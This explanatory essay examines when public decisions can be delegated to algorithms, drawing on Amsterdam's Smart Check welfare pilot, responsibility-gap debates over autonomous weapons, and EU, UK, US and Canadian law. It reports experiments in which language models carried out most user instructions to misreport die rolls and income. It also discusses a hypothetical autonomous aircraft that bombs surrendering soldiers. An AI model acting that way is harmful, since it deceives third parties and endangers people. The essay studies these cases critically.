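Delegation therefore cannot require freedom from every kind of bias, since that would usually rule out the human alternative too. An office has to decide which inequality matters most, and that depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a flag delays a payment by eight weeks. With equal precision, the system would make innocent northerners wait an average of 1.3 weeks longer, and innocent southerners 0.3 weeks. When flags burden innocent people in this way, the false positive rate is the better guide to who is harmed. If the office instead used flags to offer help with the form, a wrong flag would do little harm. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to allocate support, and limits her analysis of harm to cases where a high score brings a penalty.

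Legal tests can give yet another result. US hiring guidelines cited by NIST treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as evidence of adverse impact. If the office applied that test to the share of applicants who avoid a flag, the equal-precision version would pass, with shares of 78.4% in the north and 94.6% in the south, a ratio of 83%. The test would miss the fourfold difference in how often innocent people are flagged, because most applicants in both areas avoid a flag.

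All these calculations also assume the base rates are correct, although they may come from biased records. If 8% of applications in both areas warranted an investigation, but the office had investigated every application from the north and only a quarter of those from the south, it would have recorded rates of 8% and 2%. The same problem may affect COMPAS, because researchers usually measure reoffending by arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded difference will be larger than the real one.

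### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Few organisations have examined their systems for bias as thoroughly as Amsterdam examined Smart Check, the welfare tool described in its register entry. The city also gave journalists the model and its documentation, and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports, which published the results, had earlier learned that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, also finds that independent evaluations of such systems in use are rare.

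Welfare investigations in Amsterdam can be intrusive. Officials may ask for bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. Smart Check was eventually meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to investigators. The city hoped it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

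The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate, readable contribution from each input. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Its inputs included earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers excluded sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected in March 2022 that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications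 at around 3% and asked the city to stop. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the plan.

### The bias tests and the correction

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of past applications. Experts reinvestigated those that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
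|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

As with COMPAS, whether the flagging was fair depends on how fairness is measured. Flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, but innocent applicants were more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch.

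The city chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. That choice made the difference look smaller. The city's measure showed non-Dutch applicants about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate, which covers only innocent applicants, showed them 70% more likely. The city's measure divides by everyone in the group, including those who warrant investigation, so it gives a lower figure for a group with fewer innocent members.

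Even by this measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 warranted investigation, and 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 did. Among the non-Western applicants, giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.25 makes each set count as about 50 cases. Among the Western applicants, the 40 who warranted investigation get the weight of 1.25 and the other 60 get 0.83. The model then no longer learns that one group is more likely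 to warrant investigation.

Reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the difference in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked whether parents were worse off.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Such discrimination is hard to detect because five yes-or-no characteristics already produce 32 groups, so a trial of 1,600 applications would have only about 50 in each group.

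### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

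Part of this failure came from a threshold that was too low in practice, which the city could have raised. The threshold suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two were never compared directly. The city had reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions on bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, which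 is also a 22% difference. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the model treated both sexes alike.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

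Smart Check had a readable model, bias tests, a human rights assessment, a public register entry and consultation with the people affected. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, staff were trained not to trust the model too much, and three employees in turn checked, investigated and decided each flagged case. Meeting all these conditions was still not enough to make the system useful. A readable model shows which facts raise a score, but not whether investigators judged the past cases correctly. The testing allowed the city to stop after a few months, whereas Michigan let MiDAS accuse people automatically for almost two years.

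The people involved drew different lessons. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, since the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Chen is right that ending the pilot did not remove discrimination. But this version of the model increased the number of investigations without clearly choosing them better, so a fair comparison with the caseworkers would not have justified keeping it. Such a comparison would also have been a reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that subject.

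### The political dispute over the word

In US federal policy, "bias" now refers mainly to ideology. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order aims to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of these.

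In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets two principles for the large language models they buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of an ideology.

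GovExec (2025) reported that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies and must also bring existing contracts into compliance. Suppliers whose models break the rules risk losing federal business, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter on applying the principles.

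The Trump administration has also withdrawn guidance based on the other meaning of bias. By early December 2026, it had scrapped more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including a Biden-era document on AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

The case for the neutrality rules is that a public body serves people of every political view, so it should not give them answers adjusted to promote a cause. If a model drew women among the monks of a medieval monastery to balance the sexes, it would misinform anyone who wanted to know what the monastery was like. Much of the truth-seeking principle should be uncontroversial, since hardly anyone wants a model to hide its uncertainty.

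People who define bias as unequal harm reply that a system can discriminate without expressing an opinion. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which draws on more than ten years of research, argues that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, social security and migration. Amnesty thinks public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow AI to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions and without using protected characteristics such as sex.

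The two definitions largely concern different systems. OMB's principles cover language models, so they would not apply to a program that only scores forms, even if it flags innocent northerners four times as often as innocent southerners. A system with equal error rates could still include a chatbot that gives partisan answers.

The definitions conflict when someone adjusts a system to make its results more equal. People who understand bias as distortion see Amsterdam's reweighting as tampering with the records, while those who understand it as unequal harm see it as making up for unfairness already in them. Part of this disagreement is factual, because it depends on whether the records exaggerate one group's mistakes. An office could check this by investigating a random sample from every group. Sampling cannot resolve the rest of the disagreement, which is about how much accuracy, if any,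 to give up for a more equal distribution of mistakes.

### Whether people trust a biased system less

NIST warns that bias can reduce public trust in AI, particularly among people who feel a system has judged them unfairly for a job or a loan. But people seem to react less strongly to a machine's bias than to a person's. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) reports eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they were less likely to see the algorithm as prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

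Someone can calmly decide not to rely on a biased system, so a lack of outrage does not imply trust. The result is still worrying for delegation, because an office that moved a discriminatory practice from its caseworkers to software might receive fewer complaints even though the applicants were no better off.

People may also turn to machines to escape human bias. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman et al., 2021) reports four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Emphasising inequality in medical outcomes made participants more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first. They may have expected the algorithm to be fairer, as Amsterdam's officials did before the pilot, so the result does not show that they would prefer an algorithm they knew to be biased to an equally biased doctor.

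Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of Amsterdam's Participation Council, distrusted Smart Check from the start. She also agreed that the caseworkers' process discriminated, which she said the council had always maintained. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with what they saw as the real problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the need to document every change in a recipient's circumstances.

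## Whether some decisions should stay with people

Suppose a new version of the benefits system made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, had passed independent tests and was fair by whatever measure the city had chosen. Most people would probably let it choose which files to investigate. Many of them would still object if a system with an equally good record sent an applicant to prison for fraud.

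Three cases test whether accuracy, verification and fairness are enough to justify delegating a decision to a machine. A machine could sentence offenders more consistently than judges do. A weapon could select its own targets. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) imagines a soldier who picks a wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. In a hospital network, a machine could choose who receives each donated liver, and more patients might survive than if doctors chose. The main arguments for leaving these decisions to people are about responsibility, respect and reasons.

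### Nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer specifies how a machine behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. This arrangement fails if the machine keeps learning in use, because its rules change and neither party can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when nobody can be held responsible in such cases. He thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines because of this gap.

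Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thinks armies should give them up as weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and argues as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the risk and could neither predict nor control this choice.
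3. The commander cannot, because the order to deploy the aircraft did not determine its target.
4. The aircraft cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. So armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least that enemies owe each other, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

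Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Anyone who gives a deadly task to someone unfit for it is at least negligent, and so is a commander who gives it to an unfit machine.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

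Simpson and Müller model responsibility for autonomous weapons on responsibility for bridges. A regulator sets how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is. If it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was needed elsewhere. Regulators, manufacturers and commanders would have similar duties for an autonomous weapon. If the weapon killed a civilian even though they had all met their duties, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame.

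In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose closing even this gap with a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A volunteer has less reason than Sparrow's commander to complain of unfair punishment, but one with no influence over the machine only gives the public someone to punish. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this nominal responsibility, where the person named on paper lacks the authority to intervene. Whoever signs the blank check therefore needs the power to refuse the weapon, restrict where it operates and withdraw it.

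*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the whole responsibility gap a "mirage", arguing that a machine can bear no responsibility and so the designers, deployers and operators keep all of it. That is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't show that one of these people is at fault every time. Matthias notes that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

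The responsibility argument therefore rules out delegation only where nobody has enough knowledge and power to set limits on the machine and take responsibility for those limits. It is strongest against weapons that choose human targets in conditions their commanders cannot foresee. It has little force against using a ranking to allocate donor livers, because the body that adopts the ranking can defend it and change it. In court, the argument applies when a judge has to sign the machine's sentence, because only a judge who is free to depart from that sentence can answer for it.

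### What people ask machines to do

Holding people responsible for their instructions works less well if they will tell a machine to do things they would not be willing to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

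| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat, someone who writes rules has to order the machine to report a one as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. That is a strict standard, but their main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead.

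In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. About a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll game were to cheat, and there was no evidence that people told machines to cheat more often than they told humans to. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% in the die-roll game and 60% in a game about under-reporting income, where the tax went to the Red Cross. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. After milder reminders to be honest, three of the four models still mostly followed instructions to cheat.

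The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may refuse more often. The results for the dial and the training data are less likely to be out of date, because they depend on what people are willing to ask for. They may not apply to every task, since *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

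A manager at the benefits office who would never order staff to accuse innocent people might still set a system to "maximise savings", with much the same result. Requiring managers to write down which facts may trigger an investigation would make such a choice harder to disguise. Delegation also removes staff who might refuse to make an accusation. In Michigan, staff who were reluctant to find fraud could not stop a finding that MiDAS made alone.

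### Judgement by someone who understands

The argument from respect concerns the person on the receiving end:

1. Whoever decides that a person will die or go to prison must treat them as a person.
2. Doing so requires grasping what the decision means to them.
3. A machine cannot grasp this.
4. So a machine should not make such decisions.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, bases a wartime version of this argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even enemies must relate to each other as persons. When a machine selects the target, no human decides that this person should die. Sparrow notes that the machine may be only a tool, which would weaken the argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away doesn't know who is there either, and few people conclude that the missile, rather than the officer, did the killing.

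Sparrow falls back on the claim that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and he thinks most people see killing by robot similarly. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect*, argues that autonomous weapons convey the same attitude as accepted weapons. Sparrow's argument would also lose its force if public attitudes changed. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a firmer basis in the idea that when soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, they give it up only to other human beings.

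The argument is more convincing when applied to courts. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that defendants should be judged by those who could one day be defendants themselves, as jurors could. By this standard, a machine should not judge people unless it could also be put on trial. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that this shared vulnerability encourages mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that exchangeable roles are a means to other goals, which AI judges might achieve in other ways.

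Some of those ends could probably be achieved that way, but mercy is harder. A program can shorten sentences in circumstances that someone has listed, whereas a merciful judge may respond to something nobody thought to list. Judges are also inconsistent in their mercy, and may show more of it to defendants who resemble them. Mercy therefore gives a judge a reason to reduce a sentence that a machine proposes, but not to increase it.

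When livers are allocated, respect for patients may even favour using a machine. A surgeon may, out of sympathy, favour a patient they have met over a stranger, while a public rule treats both alike. Ranking a patient second also does not condemn them.

### Deciding for reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have argued that machines lack something that a decision to kill requires. As *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* sets it out, their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so a programmed machine cannot exercise it. The philosopher John McDowell held that any set of moral rules will sooner or later give an answer that seems wrong. One reply is that machines can learn from examples without a list of principles. Language models have made that reply much stronger since 2015.

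Their second argument does not depend on how the machine works out its answer:

1. Whoever kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine produces outputs but does not act for reasons.
3. So a machine should not decide to kill, even if it always picks the right target.

The example of a soldier who shoots only lawful targets, but out of racial hatred, shows why the first premise is appealing and also why it is a weak case for leaving the decision to people. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* points out that real soldiers can act for the wrong reasons and a machine cannot, so the argument favours humans only if they are ideal soldiers. Purves and his co-authors accept that a machine's better record could outweigh their objection.

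The second premise is also disputed, but a decision can rest on reasons even if the machine making it has none. People can decide that urgency and expected benefit should determine who gets a liver, and a machine can then apply those reasons. This division of work is harder with a prison sentence, which expresses blame, so the court has to say why this person deserves this punishment. A language model can write such a statement, but the reasons it gives may have had little effect on its answer.

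### The people a better decider would spare

Refusing to delegate can also wrong people. If the imagined soldier and machine each attacked 1,000 targets, the soldier would wrongly attack 200 and the machine 50. The people at the soldier's 150 additional wrong targets could fairly ask why keeping the decision human mattered more than their lives. Anyone who puts others at serious risk has a duty to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk, and using a more accurate decision-maker may be one such step.

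It is uncertain whether machines would be more accurate than people in war. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War in which troops admitted to war crimes and many did not know what counted as one. The survey shows how low the human standard can be, but not that machines would do better. Sparrow expects machines to do badly against insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future, though he thinks they may be reliable against ships, tanks and aircraft in a defined area.

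He also rejects the comparison with human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by saying that others kill three. He is right about the soldier, but a commander who must choose between a force that kills two and one that kills three will cause deaths either way, and the third civilian has a claim to be spared.

Fewer deaths may still not be enough. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million:

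19,000,000 ÷ 19,000,000 + 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11 deaths

The second policy saves more lives overall by making a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller would therefore allow autonomous weapons only if they put the other side's civilians at less risk than a human army would, and at as little risk as the technology permits. Soldiers have a claim to safety as well. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) discusses Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, which supports weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. Under Simpson and Müller's condition, however, an army could not protect its soldiers by endangering civilians.

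Nobody can apply that condition literally to allocating livers, because any new ranking moves some patients down. Suppose a system raised the number of survivors per 100 transplants from 80 to 88 by giving older patients lower priority. The eight extra survivors would have a strong claim, but so would the older patients. People have to decide how much age should count. Once they have, the duty favours whichever decider applies their decision with the fewest mistakes.

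A judge may have a duty to consult a machine's prediction of reoffending if it is more accurate than their own, but not to let the machine decide the sentence. Later events can show whether the prediction was right, but not whether three years in prison was the deserved term.

### Dividing the decision

A court can use machines and still leave the judgement to people. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), which compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction that human judges will be around for a while, although AI will significantly affect their work. But people can keep less of a decision than they appear to. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose screens show icons that an AI has marked as friend or foe. By marking the icons, the AI has largely determined whom the pilot fires at.

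The benefits office may let a system choose which files to investigate if the system is good enough, because that choice does not condemn anyone and an investigator can clear an applicant who was wrongly flagged. But a caseworker who has heard the applicant's account should decide whether the applicant committed fraud, because that decision assigns blame and depends on what the applicant intended. The caseworker should have the authority to reject the system's suggestion.

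## What law and policy require before and after delegation

A caseworker can reject a system's suggestion only if the office has given them the authority to do so. No property of the software can supply that authority, which has to come from law or from the office's own policy. Even with a good system, rules still have to settle four matters:

- Authority: whether the office may leave this decision to a machine at all.
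- An answerable party: which person or body must defend the decision.
- Review: who can examine an output and change it, and when.
- Redress: how the office puts a mistake right, for instance by repaying money it should not have taken.

Authority is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on how well the machine works. Suppose a statute lets an official stop a payment once satisfied that the claimant lied. If a program stops the payment and no official considers the matter, the decision may be invalid even if the program was right. The other three matter most when a system makes mistakes, and the benefits office knows that its system will wrongly flag about 950 people a year.

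### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the article is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

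A decision can count as "solely" automated even when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this reading, neither company would have had to answer fully, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court returned the case to Wiesbaden, where German judges had to determine whether a national exemption allowed such scoring, as the law firm Michalsons reports.

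If caseworkers at the benefits office opened an investigation for nearly every flag, an applicant could argue that the flag was the decision, even though a person had signed the form. The argument might fail, because the SCHUFA case involved two separate organisations, and an investigation may not affect an applicant significantly unless the office stops the payment in the meantime. The court also didn't specify how often someone must follow a score before this counts as drawing strongly on it.

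### The AI Act's duties and their postponement

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not necessarily take a system outside its rules. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an example that closely matches the invented benefits office. A system checks benefit applications for irregularities and signs of fraud, and a case handler takes over whenever it flags an application. The Commission regards the system as high-risk because a flag determines whether an application faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. Software that only recommends which member of staff should handle an application is not high-risk.

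The Act divides duties between the system's maker and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Makers must also enable these overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them.

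*Article 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also requires public bodies to assess, before they first use a system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. They must send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the EU AI Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between makers and users, and that a duty to enable awareness of this bias will be hard to enforce. For example, the supplier of a system used in a benefits office can put a warning on the screen, but the office decides how much time a caseworker has for each file, and awareness does little if the caseworker has no time to act on it.

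None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The stated reason is that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

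Systems already in use on the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installed a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would also have a reason to avoid improving the system, because a significant design change would make the requirements apply sooner.

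### Britain's shift from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, an organisation can generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so decisions about a disability benefit would be harder to automate than decisions about a housing benefit.

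These safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act leaves that phrase largely undefined, although ministers can specify what counts with Parliament's approval. Under the practical test in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance in the spring. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The regulator must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

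Under both the British Act and Article 22, a person loses the special right to demand human intervention afterwards if a human reviewer was meaningfully involved in the decision. If that reviewer has real authority but seldom notices mistakes, applicants may be worse protected than under an openly automated procedure with a good appeal. The benefits office should therefore offer the same appeal whether or not a caseworker has read the file.

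### American rules for agencies and for Colorado

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget, sets the main rules for US federal agencies. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

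Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also seek feedback and, "when appropriate", offer people who are harmed a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. A named individual must also sign to accept the risk, which makes it harder for the agency to claim later that nobody was in charge.

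Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt. The memo creates no rights for the public, so an applicant cannot sue to enforce it. It does not cover a city benefits office or a state agency like Michigan's.

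Some states have their own laws. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the new law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions, including decisions about essential government services.

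ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose the use of automated decision-making technology and to keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so people harmed by a violation depend on that office to act.

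### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system before using it and to publish the result. The department fills in a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people affected, and the resulting score places the system on one of four levels. These range from decisions with little effect that the department can easily reverse (level I) to decisions with very serious and irreversible effects (level IV). Requirements grow stricter with each level, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

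This is more precise than a general demand for oversight, but the department scores its own system. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system scoring 58% of the maximum would be at level III, which starts at 51%. The deduction would lower its score to about 49%, which is level II, so the department could let the system decide alone. The safeguards may well justify that, but they don't make a mistake any less harmful to the people affected.

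### Programs that only follow rules

The Canadian directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including programs that follow fixed rules. Several other regimes are narrower. Vought's memo excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations*, the British regulator's draft guidance also excludes systems that only apply rules set by a person, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, which probably excludes the simplest programs.

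Michigan's MiDAS software followed fixed rules, so a state that adopted the federal definition of AI could run the same software again without triggering these safeguards. Lawmakers have a reason to exclude rule-based software, since nearly all office software applies rules and few people want to require impact assessments for spreadsheets. But they could still exempt spreadsheets if the safeguards depended on how seriously a decision affects people, as they do in the Canadian directive, and losing a tax refund harms a person just as much when the formula is simple.

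### When human review is worth its cost

Nearly all these rules rely on a person who reviews the machine's output. Review takes time, so it is worth paying for only if it prevents enough harm:

chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss from each error > cost of reviewing

At the benefits office, 950 of the 1,350 flags are wrong, so the chance that a flag is wrong is about 0.70. Suppose a wrongful investigation costs the applicant and the office $200 between them, and reviewing a flag costs $30. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong flags, review prevents an average loss of 0.70 × 0.5 × 200, or about $70 per flag. If the reviewer catches only a tenth, it prevents a loss of about $14 per flag, which is less than the $30 review costs.

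| Wrong flags caught | Loss prevented per flag | Gain over 1,350 flags, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 475 (50%) | $70 | $54,500 |
| About 203 (21%) | $30 | None |
| 95 (10%) | $14 | −$21,500 |

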